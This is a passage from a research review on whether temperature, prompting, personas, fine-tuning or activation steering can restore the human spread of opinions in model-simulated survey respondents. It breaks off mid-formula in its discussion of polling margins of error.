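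*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) measured the diversity of opinions directly. Seven models answered 100 open-ended questions from real users, and another model extracted the separate opinions from each answer. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 had a negligible effect on how different those opinions were. A one-sentence persona such as "You are an elementary school teacher" increased diversity 2.5 times as much as the best of four simple alternatives, including the higher temperature. This fits the argument about wording, although 1.0 is not a high temperature and larger increases might do more. *Large language models that replace human participants* tested higher temperatures and found that GPT-4's answers never became more varied in meaning than people's. Their word sequences became more varied than people's only at T = 1.4, where the answers were incoherent.

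Training may also leave a model with few choices that temperature can affect. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), temperature appreciably affected the stories of only one of the models tested, a version with supervised fine-tuning. The similarity among its stories fell from 99.2 to 76.9 as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0.

Drawing one token at a time can even make whole answers less diverse at a higher temperature. In an example from Skobelev and colleagues, a model stops at once with a probability of 0.4, and otherwise continues to one of 100 equally likely endings. Two runs give the same output with a probability of

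0.4² + 0.6² × 0.01 ≈ 0.16.

Raising the temperature moves the first choice towards 50–50 but doesn't change the endings, so the probability of a match rises towards 0.25. Similarly, in a survey, a higher temperature could make a model refuse to answer more often and so give fewer of its varied replies.

*Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (Lee and Jeon, 2025) tested whether models portray some groups as more alike than others because they choose words with more certainty when writing about those groups. Greater certainty would tend to make a model's stories about a group more similar to one another. Six models wrote 30-word stories about Black men, Black women, white men and white women, using 200 prompt templates, such as one about a person facing a moral dilemma.

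In five of the six models, stories about Black people were more alike in meaning than stories about white people. Stories about women were more alike than stories about men, also in five of the six. A second analysis used the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position in the text to calculate the entropy and the chance that two randomly drawn tokens would differ.

The models were no more certain when writing about women than about men. For race, only two models showed a difference on both measures, and it was small, about 5% of the average entropy. DeepSeek V3 was more certain when writing about Black people, and Chocolatine-Fusion 14B was less certain. Chocolatine was also the only model whose stories about Black people were more varied. Certainty and similarity therefore went together for race in these two models, but not in the other models or for gender.

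Lee and Jeon conclude that the bias comes from what models have learned about groups, which would explain why changing the temperature in an earlier experiment did not remove it. The result is consistent with stories that use different words but repeat the same themes. Because the study compared groups in very short stories, it can't show why political answers are narrow overall. Still, the result makes it unlikely that a higher temperature would correct a model that treats one group as more uniform than another, since the model is usually about equally certain of its words for both.

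### Models without a temperature setting

Users of some recent models can't change the temperature. Requesting a temperature of 0.2 produces an error because the model supports only the default value of 1, according to an error message quoted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. One user attributes this to GPT-5 being a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, but another objects that this is no reason to remove the setting.

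The restriction also complicates comparisons between models. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) requested a temperature of 0.7 for all 37 of its models, but several ran at their default instead. Anthropic had withdrawn the setting for Claude Opus 4.7, and the study's software did not apply it to the GPT-5 models. A difference in spread between two models in such a study may partly reflect a difference in temperature. A researcher who wants more varied answers from a model with a fixed temperature has to change the prompt, adjust the answers afterwards or use a different model.

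## Experiments that raise the temperature

Several teams have raised the temperature on models that still allow it and compared the answers with real people's. The spread of answers may stay the same, or grow but remain well below the human level. It may also grow because the model gives answers that don't resemble anyone's. This is easy to mistake for success because many measures of diversity go up.

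### Free-text answers from GPT-4

In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson found that models' answers were generally less diverse than those of the groups they imitated. They also tested higher temperatures on four of the groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The questions for these groups were about healthcare, gun regulation and what life in America is like for someone like them. They collected 100 answers at each setting.

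Their first measure of diversity was the share of words and word pairs in an answer that hardly any other answer contained. For two others, the researchers used a program to turn each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and measured how far apart the lists were. For the fourth, people placed their own answers on a five-point scale, such as from conservative to liberal, and GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers on the same scale. The researchers then counted how many of the five positions appeared.

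GPT-4 was tested at temperatures of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. It surpassed people only in its use of rare words, and only at 1.4, where it wrote phrases such as "potions cutramTes frequently sandwiched". It covered fewer positions than people did at all three temperatures, and at 1.0 it tended to cover only three of the five. The number of positions covered matters most for polling. High temperatures also have an advantage on this measure, because one stray answer in a hundred is enough to add a position.

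Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, a small open model, gave much the same result over a wider range of temperatures, and its output was incoherent by 1.8. Its developer had removed moralising replies from the training data, so safety training can't easily explain why a higher temperature added so little diversity to its answers.

Wang and colleagues suggest a higher temperature to researchers who are going to use a model anyway, because it produced more diversity than the default. But the increase in diversity of meaning was too small to reach the human level, and much of the added variety in wording was nonsense. The measured human level may itself be slightly too low, because some of the human answers may have been generated by a language model. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 human answers and suspected this of up to eight answers in a set.

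### Choosing between two policies

In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) had models choose between two policy proposals by replying "A" or "B", a format that leaves no room for nonsense. The human data come from websites where volunteers repeatedly made such choices. The researchers took 20 choices each from 1,991 Chilean adults, and from 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults who took part around the presidential elections of 2022. Open models from Alibaba (Qwen3), Google (Gemma 4) and Mistral (Ministral 3) then made the same choices, using personas that gave only each person's age, sex and position on a left–right scale.

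People saw different pairs of proposals, so the researchers measured spread on a map. Each participant and each proposal is a point, and a neural network moves the points until they predict the choices as well as possible. The researchers made one map from people's choices and a separate one from each model's. They then rotated, shifted and rescaled the model's map until its proposals lined up with the human ones as closely as possible. If the participants on a model's map sit close together, they all want much the same things. (A pending patent application for the mapping method names both researchers as inventors.)

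In Chile, nine models ran at temperatures of 0, 0.2 and 0.7. The table shows the variance of the simulated participants' positions as a percentage of the human variance.

| | T = 0 | T = 0.2 | T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2.9 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
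| Ministral 3 3B | 5.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.2 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 1.5 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| Average | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3.1 |

Between temperatures of 0 and 0.7, the average variance ratio rose from 0.028 to 0.031, which corresponds to SD ratios of 0.17 and 0.18. This is best read as no consistent effect, because the variance went up in five models and down in four, and the average was lowest at a temperature of 0.2. Each figure also comes from a single map, and starting the map from different random positions can change the result.

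Raising the temperature also didn't bring the models' choices closer to those of the people they represented. Average agreement was 54.2% at a temperature of 0 and 54.0% at 0.7, while chance would give 50%. A statistical model that used only each proposal's popularity predicted 68% of people's last two choices.

A temperature of 0.7 is still quite low. A model that picks proposal B over proposal A 10% of the time at a temperature of 1 does so only about 4% of the time at 0.7. The Chilean test therefore shows the effect of restoring part of the randomness that a temperature of 0 removes, but not the effect of temperatures above 1.

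With the short personas, however, random sampling could make a large difference. The 1,991 Chileans had only 607 different combinations of age, sex and political position, and 87% of the people shared theirs with somebody else. At a temperature of 0, a model should give everyone with the same description the same answer to the same pair, which removes any disagreement among them. Sampling at a higher temperature should restore some of it.

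One likely reason a higher temperature didn't restore the spread is that each position on the map combines 18 choices. A real person's departures from the typical choices are related, so together they move the person across the map. When a model draws each choice separately, its departures are unrelated and mostly cancel out. Some of the human spread is also noise, because 18 choices are too few to place a person precisely, so a perfect simulation might not need to match all of it. But that noise could hardly explain a shortfall of 97%.

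A higher temperature also made some models' answers more one-sided. Qwen3 14B gave the same letter in about 61% of held-out choices at a temperature of 0 and in 81% at 0.7. The more common letter's share rose in seven of the nine models, though usually by much less. This can happen even though sampling makes each choice less certain. If a model is nearly sure of A in most pairs, those answers hardly change, while its narrow preferences for B move towards an even split.

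### Changes in the prompt that mattered more

In the same study, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia also swapped the two proposals, so that A became B, for three of the models at a temperature of 0. This changed 17 to 31% of the choices in Chile and 12 to 30% in France and Brazil, depending on the model and on whether the persona included the person's political position. A policy preference shouldn't depend on which proposal comes first. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the variance figures, and the researchers don't report how many choices changed with the temperature. But sampling mostly changes choices where the two proposals had similar probabilities, and a swap probably changes many of the same ones. If so, some of the variety that a higher temperature adds comes from choices that were already arbitrary.

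In another test, the researchers added a few words to explain the political scale, such as "1 = extreme left; 10 = extreme right". They tried this on Qwen3 32B after its simulated Chileans divided over the proposals in the opposite direction from real Chileans. For each proposal, they calculated how much more the right liked it than the left. The correlation between the model's figures and those for real people was −0.44 without the explanation and +0.41 with it. The added words changed 28% of the choices in Chile, 21% in France and 22% in Brazil.

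The political divisions became more realistic, but the variance among the simulated Chilean participants fell from 6.2% to 1.6% of the human variance. In France and Brazil, the variance rose to 28% and 19% of the human variance when the proposals were in their original order, but it did not rise when the order was reversed.

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia tested France and Brazil only at temperature 0, where the models' variance averaged 9 to 11% of the human variance in France and 3 to 4% in Brazil. They also redrew the maps for three models in each of the three countries, using 30 different starting positions for each model. All 270 redrawn maps were narrower than the matching human map.

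### How close each person is to a synthetic respondent

Maps summarise many answers in two dimensions, which could hide some of the variety. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Yusuke Kumagae and Masahiro Kaneko compare whole sets of answers instead. They used the American parts of the World Values Survey and the 2024 American National Election Studies, with 100 questions from each. The distance between two respondents is the average difference between their answers. For each real person, the researchers found the nearest synthetic respondent and calculated

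respondent coverage gap = D(person to nearest synthetic respondent) ÷ D(person to nearest other person).

Here D is the 95th percentile, the distance that only the most isolated 5% exceed. Suppose 95% of people have another person within a distance of 0.20, but the distance must increase to 0.25 for 95% to have a synthetic respondent within it. The coverage gap is then 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25. A gap of 1 means that the synthetic sample covers people as well as a second human sample would. Kumagae and Kaneko confirmed this with real second samples, which scored 1.00.

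A second measure, the off-support ratio, looks in the opposite direction:

off-support ratio = D(synthetic respondent to nearest person) ÷ D(person to nearest other person).

If this ratio is well above 1, the model generates respondents whose combinations of answers are unusually far from any real person's. If it is below 1 while the coverage gap is above 1, the synthetic respondents cluster around a few typical real people, and the other real people have no similar synthetic respondent.

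For the temperature test, six models generated 100 respondents for each of 41 groups in the World Values Survey and 37 in the election survey. A group could be everyone in the survey or people who shared up to eight traits. These are the averages for the World Values Survey:

| | Coverage gap, T = 0.1 | Coverage gap, T = 1.5 | Off-support ratio, T = 0.1 | Off-support ratio, T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
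| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.270 | 1.271 | 0.939 | 1.044 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.221 | 1.216 | 0.827 | 0.838 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.290 | 1.257 | 0.812 | 1.087 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.203 | 1.205 | 0.776 | 0.801 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.261 | 1.285 | 0.970 | 1.076 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.277 | 1.276 | 0.708 | 0.716 |

Neither number changed much for Llama even at this temperature, probably because one answer to most questions already had nearly all the probability. Gemini and Gemma hardly changed either.

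The other three models did become more varied, but their synthetic respondents moved away from real people, and the real people who had nobody similar in the sample mostly did not gain a closer match. Qwen's off-support ratio at a temperature of 1 was 0.98, almost the same as the human value. A researcher who looked only at that number would conclude that the temperature was right, but the coverage gap at the same setting was 1.27. In the election survey, the three models' off-support ratios reached 1.20 to 1.30 at a temperature of 1.5, which means that their most unusual respondents were 20 to 30% further from the nearest real person than isolated real people are from one another.

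Kumagae and Kaneko also tried a method that needs no language model. It draws each answer at random from the group's real percentages, independently of the person's other answers. This produces many odd combinations of opinions, yet its coverage gap was 1.16 in the World Values Survey and 1.27 in the election survey, lower than every model's at every temperature. The method has an unfair advantage because it uses the real percentages, which a researcher with no survey would not have. A second method that also copies the correlations between pairs of questions reduced the gap to 1.04 and 1.09. Including these correlations clearly helps to reach the missing people, but raising the temperature can't add correlations.

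Generating more respondents is another way to get rarer answers. With 10,000 synthetic respondents for every 100 people in a group, the gaps for Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss on the World Values Survey were still 1.09 to 1.13, while the gap for the method that draws answers independently was almost 1. So the models can produce some of the missing combinations, but only very rarely.

The main result in favour of a higher temperature is that Qwen's coverage gap fell from 1.290 to 1.257, about a ninth of the way to 1. Part of this fall may be an artefact of missing answers. At a temperature of 1.5, the researchers' software couldn't read about 10% of Qwen's answers and treated them as missing. Two respondents who can be compared on fewer questions are more likely to look similar by chance, which lowers the coverage gap. However, the gap had already fallen to 1.268 at a temperature of 1, so missing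 answers can't explain the whole improvement. In the election survey, the gap was slightly larger at 1.5 than at 0.1.

### Where a higher temperature increased the spread

The clearest gain in spread comes from a survey of Europeans' attitudes to AI at work. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) used the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, with up to 12,583 participants aged 18 to 65 from all 27 member states. The personas included occupation, education, financial difficulties, trust in institutions and views of the EU. Each model answered all the questions for a person in one reply, on scales from 1 to 4. The researchers averaged the answers into three indices, which measure general views of AI, its expected effects on work, and support for particular uses such as recruitment or monitoring staff.

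The researchers ran four models at a temperature of 0.5 and three of them again at 0.2 and 1.0, leaving out Claude because repeating its run would have cost too much. The table shows how the standard deviation changed between 0.2 and 1.0. The human figures are calculated from the SD ratios in the study.

| | People | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General views | 0.58 | 0.491 → 0.514 | 0.450 → 0.450 | 0.767 → 0.771 |
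| Effects on work | 0.60 | 0.466 → 0.492 | 0.423 → 0.416 | 0.580 → 0.586 |
| Particular uses | 0.65 | 0.531 → 0.535 | 0.360 → 0.366 | 0.368 → 0.369 |

At the higher temperature, GPT-4.1 mini's standard deviation grew by about 5% on general views and 6% on effects. Its answers were already fairly varied, so these small increases made up about a quarter of the shortfall on general views and a fifth on effects. The higher temperature made up almost none of the shortfall on particular uses. Gemini and Grok barely changed. Grok's general views were too varied at both the lowest and highest temperatures, while its views on particular uses remained much too uniform.

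Averaging the answers also hides some of the effect of temperature. If a higher temperature adds unrelated random variation to each of five answers, the variance of their average grows by only a fifth as much as the variance of a single answer, so the spread on individual questions may have grown more than the table shows. This random variation would bring the spread on single questions closer to that of human answers, but it would do little to reproduce the differences between people who are generally enthusiastic about AI and people who are generally wary of it.

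Raising the temperature did not correct errors in the average answers. At 0.5, Grok's support for particular uses was 0.69 points below people's, on a scale with a three-point range. Changing the temperature moved none of the three models' averages by more than about 0.02. It did change individual synthetic respondents' answers. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues compared the same respondents' scores at 0.2 and 1.0 with their scores at 0.5, and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.97, which were lower at 1.0 than at 0.2. Two runs at 0.5 would also differ somewhat, so temperature isn't responsible for all of the change.

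In the Chilean study, Ministral 3 14B had the largest increase in variance, from 1.5% of the human figure at temperature 0 to 4.7% at 0.7. The distance between its average left-wing and right-wing participants also rose, from 9% to 26% of the human distance. This could be a real improvement or a quirk of one map, but the model did not get better at predicting people's choices. Agreement was 54.6% at temperature 0 and 54.4% at 0.7. Qwen3 32B's variance fell from 6.2% to 3.6%.

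There is even less sign that a higher temperature brings a model closer to individuals' opinions. In the Chilean study, the biggest gain in agreement was 0.6 percentage points, for Qwen3 8B between temperatures of 0 and 0.2, and it disappeared at 0.7. The digital twins of Peng and colleagues did slightly better at 0 than at 0.7. Neither result counts against using a higher temperature to describe a whole population, where the aim is to get the right mix of answers.

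### Few tests above a temperature of 1

OpenAI's temperature scale runs from 0 to 2, and many tests use only the lower half. The Chilean study stopped at 0.7, while the Eurobarometer study and Yao's comparison of opinions in open-ended answers stopped at 1.0. Tsai and Lai (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Perceiving*, set the temperature at 1.0 so that the answers would vary. They had synthetic consumers judge logos and other visual marketing, a subject far from politics. The synthetic consumers reproduced less than half of the spread in people's answers, and giving them more varied demographic traits did not restore the missing variation.

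Tests that stop at a temperature of 1 can show how much of a model's own variety a lower temperature removes, but they give little evidence about whether a higher temperature can add more. The tests that did go higher are discouraging. Models break down at very different temperatures. GPT-4 was writing nonsense at 1.4. At 1.5, the software could not read a tenth of Qwen3.5 9B's answers, but it could still read about 99% of the answers from the three other open models in that study. Those three models could probably go higher, but nobody seems to have tested how far on political questions.

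Small samples make it harder to tell a weak effect from none. An opinion that the model gives 2% of the time will be missing from 13% of 100-answer samples, so the count of positions in the study by Wang and colleagues can change by chance alone. The Chilean and Eurobarometer studies are much larger, but they collected only one answer per persona and question at each temperature. They therefore can't separate disagreement between personas from variation within one persona's answers, where a higher temperature should have its main effect.

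When the answer to a question is a single letter, researchers with an open model could avoid both problems. One call gives the model's probabilities for A and B, and the temperature formula converts them into the exact probabilities at any other temperature. A single pass through the Chilean questions would show how each model answers as each persona at temperatures of 0.7, 1.5 or 3, with no sampling error.

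## Methods that try to restore the spread

To restore the spread of opinion, a method needs information about how people disagree. That information may already be in the model but not appear in a single answer, or researchers may have to supply it from real surveys. Researchers have tried changing the question, the personas, the model's probabilities, its training and its internal activity. Only some tested their methods on questions or people not used to develop them, and a pollster needs that test to know whether a method will work on a new question.

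### Asking for percentages instead of answers

The simplest change is to ask for the percentages directly. A researcher asks the model once what share of conservative white women would choose each option, instead of telling it twenty times to answer as a conservative white woman.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared asking a model for a single answer 20 times with asking it to state the whole distribution of answers. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, and sorted Americans into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race. On average, the standard deviation of the single answers was 0.423 lower than in the real group, mainly because the model often chose the same option all 20 times. The standard deviation of the stated distributions was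 0.042 too high on average. (The unit is probably one step on the answer scale, since some of the reported differences are too large for a scale from 0 to 1.) The stated distribution matched the real answers more closely overall in 77% of cases. Single answers sometimes did better when nearly everyone in the real group agreed.

A distribution can have the right spread but the wrong mean. The mean of a stated distribution was off by about 15% of the scale's length, or 15 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, and the errors were largest for very conservative groups. GPT-4o-mini's training data may also include some of the results, because the survey data came out seven months before the training data ends.

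Gong and colleagues also tried to predict the errors from the group and the wording of the question. On questions they had held back, their statistical model explained 69% of the variation in the error in spread, but only 27% for the error in the mean. For the repeated single answers, it did worse than assuming an average error every time. A pollster could therefore get some warning that a distribution is too wide or too narrow, but much less warning that it is centred in the wrong place.

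Two studies from October 2026 also support using stated distributions. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) found them to be the strongest single method it compared. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had 30, 50 or 100 personas either choose one option each or state a distribution each, then combined the results. With both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, the averaged distributions were consistently closer to the real ones than the combined choices were.

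This was a hard test for single choices, though, because the personas came from one demographic fact, such as being female, and the researchers appear to have run the model at a temperature of 0. Thirty nearly identical personas will then mostly choose the same option, and many options received no choices.

Jang and colleagues found that asking a model to state the distribution of answers also beat the standard persona method, using one call per question instead of 100. But one of their three open models returned a distribution for only 82 of the 100 questions. Their prompt has the same structure as verbalized sampling, a 2025 technique in which the model lists the possible answers with a probability for each. If the model writes "support 60%, oppose 40%", a random number generator can then draw as many answers as the researcher wants. The model only has to estimate the split, which instruction-tuned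 models do better than drawing answers from it.

### More detail or more people

Another approach is to make the personas differ more. Yao found that stating a persona's occupation in one sentence increased the diversity of opinions far more than raising the temperature did, and also tested longer descriptions. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location did not consistently increase diversity, and reduced it in three of the seven models. Education, income, religion and politics added almost nothing. A life story of about 150 words increased diversity somewhat, but the occupation sentence had already produced most of the gain.

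Adding different personas widened the range of opinions more than describing the same personas at greater length. When Yao divided 20 personas into four random groups, about three-quarters of the kinds of opinion in each group did not appear in the others. Some of this difference is due to chance, since two random halves of the answers to the same prompt also differed in about 30% of their kinds of opinion.

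Personas increased the number of kinds of opinion by 82% when each one answered follow-up questions in a private interview, but by only 15% in a group discussion, probably because the participants read one another's answers and converged. The two formats produced largely different opinions, so Yao recommends combining them.

These results concern the range of opinions a model can express. Yao had no human answers for comparison, so a method that gave a fringe view the same weight as a majority view would still score well. That might not matter to a researcher looking for arguments to include in a questionnaire, but it would matter to someone estimating public opinion.

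Lee and colleagues compared detailed personas with real survey results. Claude wrote descriptions of people from their film reviews, shopping histories or answers to another survey, and then answered a new survey as those people. These personas rarely matched the real results better than a single fact such as "You are Male". One reason was that Claude often guessed people's demographics wrongly, which put some personas in the wrong group. Assigning personas to groups by people's true demographics usually reduced the error.

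Personas built from the target survey worked better. The researchers took 60 questions from the General Social Survey, wrote each description from the person's true demographics and their answers to 80% of the questions, and tested it on the other 20%. On average over three runs, 13.4% of answers would have to move to another option to match the real distribution, compared with 14.9% with a single demographic fact. That is a small improvement for descriptions that drew on up to 48 answers per person. Without the true demographics, the detailed personas did worse than the single fact, at 16.3%.

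### Value personas and a reweighting that keeps the mean

Abels and colleagues also used people's survey answers but selected them differently. Their May 2026 method starts with ten World Values Survey questions that political scientists use to place countries on a map of values. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression.

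The researchers picked real participants from a country and had a language model turn each answer to the ten questions into a sentence beginning with "You". A participant's ten sentences make up a value persona. The researchers told the model to word the sentences so that they don't invite unwarranted inferences, such as that a person who opposes homosexuality is conservative about everything. Sentences written without this precaution gave less accurate results.

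A model then answered 35 other questions as each persona. The researchers read its probabilities for the answer options and averaged them over all the personas from that country. They tested 12 models on ten countries and territories, most chosen for their unusual positions on the map. In most combinations of model and country, value personas predicted the average answer better than a country name or a list of demographic facts. The improvement was largest for places such as Ghana, which are rare in training data. The answers also varied more, but still much less than people's.

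The next step widens each distribution. A higher temperature alone would usually pull the mean towards the middle of the scale, so the method adds a second factor:

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × exp(β rₖ).

Here pₖ is the model's probability for option k, rₖ is the option's number on the scale, and qₖ is the new probability after rescaling so the probabilities add to 1. The first factor is the ordinary temperature formula. The second moves probability up the scale if β is positive and down if it is negative. For each T, a numerical search finds the β that restores the original mean.

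In the five-point example from the discussion of temperature, where the model gives option 4 a probability of 0.900, the required β at T = 2 is about 0.27.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.040 | 0.900 | 0.050 | 3.99 | 0.37 |
| T = 2 | 0.021 | 0.063 | 0.133 | 0.633 | 0.149 | 3.83 | 0.83 |
| T = 2, mean kept | 0.010 | 0.038 | 0.105 | 0.648 | 0.199 | 3.99 | 0.74 |

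If the researcher does this for each persona separately, the differences between the personas' averages stay the same. The method adds only within-persona variance, which models usually lack. But if a model exaggerates the difference between two groups, the method doesn't correct it.

T still has to be estimated from real data. Abels and colleagues set it for each question using the value that worked best on all the other questions. The variance of the calibrated answers came much closer to the human level, and the error in the predicted averages stayed the same because calibration doesn't change the means. However, the personas came from participants in the same survey, so the method wasn't tested on new people.

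Keeping the mean is a drawback when the mean is wrong. GPT-5.4's simulated Singaporeans all answered 1 out of 10 when asked whether benefits fraud is justifiable, while real Singaporeans averaged 2.51. Any spread would raise the model's mean above 1, so the method can't add any. It also doesn't work for questions whose options have no order, such as which party to vote for.

The method also does not predict individuals any better, as Abels and colleagues acknowledge. Each persona's expected answer does not change. If the model's expected answer is 4 for someone who really answered 1, it will now generate a 1 slightly more often for that persona, but it will do so equally often for every other persona with the same probabilities.

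### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on real survey answers. Skobelev and colleagues did this in September 2026 with four small models from Google and Alibaba, each with at most about 4 billion parameters. They used 376 questions from the General Social Survey, 53 from the World Values Survey and 44 from the American National Election Studies. Each training example contained one person's answer to one question and a short persona with facts such as age, sex, region and education.

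They measured diversity by how often two answers to the same question match:

collision ratio = chance that two of the model's answers match ÷ share of pairs of real people who match.

The people in each pair belong to the same demographic group, so the ratio measures disagreement among people with the same persona. If 40% of pairs in a group agree and the model's answers match 80% of the time, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers differ as often as people's answers do.

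Before training, the median ratio was between 1.61 and 2.92 for three of the models, depending on the survey. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, it was within 10% of 1 for all four models on all three surveys. Very small training sets could move the ratio further from 1. On the General Social Survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio started at 0.99 and rose as high as 2.22 before it returned to near 1.

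Fine-tuning can work because it uses the same logarithmic penalty as pretraining, which is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real shares. Skobelev and colleagues prove that

|difference in the chance of a match| ≤ √(KL divergence),

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the amount by which the model's average penalty exceeds the lowest possible one. If the excess is 0.01, the model's chance of a match can be off by at most 0.10. Training that brings the penalty close to its minimum therefore has to bring diversity close to the human level as well.

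The 3,000 examples cover 376 questions, which leaves about eight answers per question, far too few to learn how each demographic group divides. At that stage, the models may mostly have learned to be less certain in general. A model can have a good collision ratio without giving the right answers. Qwen3.5-2B had a nearly perfect median ratio on the General Social Survey before any training, yet every untrained model put at least 32% of the probability on the wrong options in the median case. That error kept falling as the training sets grew, reaching between 6 and 11% with the full sets of 1.5 to 4.7 million examples.

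The researchers also compared the models with people whose answers they had kept out of the training data. The median ratios were between 1.01 and 1.08, so the models had not merely copied the variety in their training sample. But the test used the same questions as the training, and a pollster who already has thousands of answers to a question has less need for a model to answer it.

The best evidence on new questions comes from a 2025 study by Suh and colleagues, which *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists among attempts to validate simulations. They fine-tuned models to match the distributions of answers within groups, then tested them on survey waves and groups left out of the training, and on a different survey. Compared with prompting alone, fine-tuning closed 38 to 54% of the gap to the human distributions. Abels and colleagues cite the same study as evidence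 that fine-tuned models do less well on unseen questions. These descriptions can both be right if training helps on new questions, but less than on familiar ones.

### Injecting identity into the model's internal activity

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns every token into a long list of numbers. In *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared these numbers across 500 simulated people. The numbers for different people became more distinct in the middle layers and then more alike in the last ones. The researchers concluded that the effect of a written persona fades as the model processes the text, and tried to renew it inside the network.

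To do this, they had the model answer 40 questions under several instructions to play, for instance, a married person. They averaged the model's internal numbers over these answers and subtracted the average for all marital statuses. The resulting list of numbers, called a vector, represents being married. They made vectors for 13 characteristics, including sex, education, religion and social class. When the model later answered as a particular person, they added the vectors for that person's characteristics to the internal numbers in selected layers.

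The program also added random noise, so that people with the same characteristics would differ. Finally, it translated each prompt into one of five languages, chosen at random, and added a vector for that language.

The test used 259 questions from the World Values Survey, 100 of its participants and four open models. With an ordinary written persona, the KL divergence from the real distributions was between 0.81 and 1.22, depending on the model. With the full method, it fell to between 0.40 and 0.58. Sampling at a temperature of 2 gave 0.71 to 1.24, but the researchers tested it without a persona, which put it at a disadvantage in the comparison.

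Removing the random noise raised the divergence to between 0.57 and 0.73. The noise therefore produced about a third to a half of the improvement over a written persona, even though it contains no information about anyone's opinions. In three of the four models, the method without noise did worse than one that turns the same demographic facts into a life story.

The reported match in diversity is also weaker than it looks. For Llama, the overall difference in entropy between the model's answers and people's was 0.004, but the differences within the four subject areas ranged from 0.016 to 0.060. The overall difference can only be smaller than all four if areas where the model's answers vary too much cancel out areas where they vary too little.

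The method needs real people's demographic details but doesn't train on their opinions. However, Wang and colleagues used real answers to choose the layers, by testing which ones brought one of the models closest to the human distributions. They don't describe setting any questions aside for the final test, so the results may be somewhat too favourable.

### Matching percentages and matching people

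The methods differ most in the human data they need and in how hard a test they have passed:

| Method | What it changes | Human data needed | Tested on new questions? | Tested on new people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated distributions | The question | None | Yes, unless the model had seen the results | Nothing fitted to people |
| More varied personas and conversations | The prompts | None | No human comparison | No human comparison |
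| Personas from survey history | The persona | Each person's other answers and demographics | Yes | No |
| Value personas with the mean kept | The persona and the probabilities | Ten value answers per person, and other answers to set T | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning by Skobelev and colleagues | The model | About 3,000 answers for the right diversity, many more for accuracy | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning by Suh and colleagues | The model | Group results from many survey questions | Yes | Yes, on new groups |
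| Identity injection | Internal activity | Demographics, and some answers to choose layers | No separate test | No separate test |

Every comparison with human data in this table checks one question at a time. A method can pass all of them and still get combinations of opinions wrong, for example by generating too few respondents who want both generous welfare and strict policing. Stated distributions, personas from survey history, value personas, fine-tuning and identity injection have been shown to bring answers to single questions closer to the human distribution, but none of the studies checked whether these methods also reproduce the combinations of opinions that real people hold.

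Perfectly matching the real distribution of answers to each question would not be enough. Kumagae and Kaneko's method does this by drawing each answer independently from the real percentages, but it still left the most isolated real people too far from any synthetic respondent.

Stated distributions are the furthest from solving this problem, because they don't describe individual respondents. A researcher could ask the model for the share of people who hold each combination of opinions, but ten questions with five options each have 9,765,625 combinations. Drawing each answer separately from its own stated distribution produces answers that are unrelated to one another, as Kumagae and Kaneko's method does, but with less accurate percentages.

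Value personas have an advantage here because each one copies the values of a single real person, and those values can link that person's answers to different questions. The reweighting weakens these links. In the earlier example of two mirror-image personas answering two questions, it lowers the correlation between the answers from 0.88 to 0.64, while a plain temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.50. The reweighting also can't supply the links between answers among people who share a persona.

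The noise in identity injection has the same weakness. The program draws new noise for every token, so it can't give a simulated person a quirk that persists across answers. Drawing the noise once per person and keeping it for the whole survey would make that possible, but random quirks may not resemble the ways real people differ.

Fine-tuning could probably do the most to restore the spread, because whole questionnaires contain the missing links between a person's answers. Skobelev and colleagues trained on one answer at a time, so the model had no information about which answers came from the same person. If each training example also included the person's earlier answers, the logarithmic penalty would reward the model for learning which opinions go together. The same surveys could supply both training and test data, as long as the researchers kept some people and some questions out of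 the training set.

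## What this means for polls, campaigns and research

None of these methods fully restores the disagreement missing from model-generated opinions. Standard polling statistics depend on that disagreement, so an analyst who applies them to synthetic respondents will report results that look far more precise than they are.

### Why more synthetic respondents don't help

Pollsters calculate the margin of error from the standard error, which for an average is

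standard error = SD ÷ √n,

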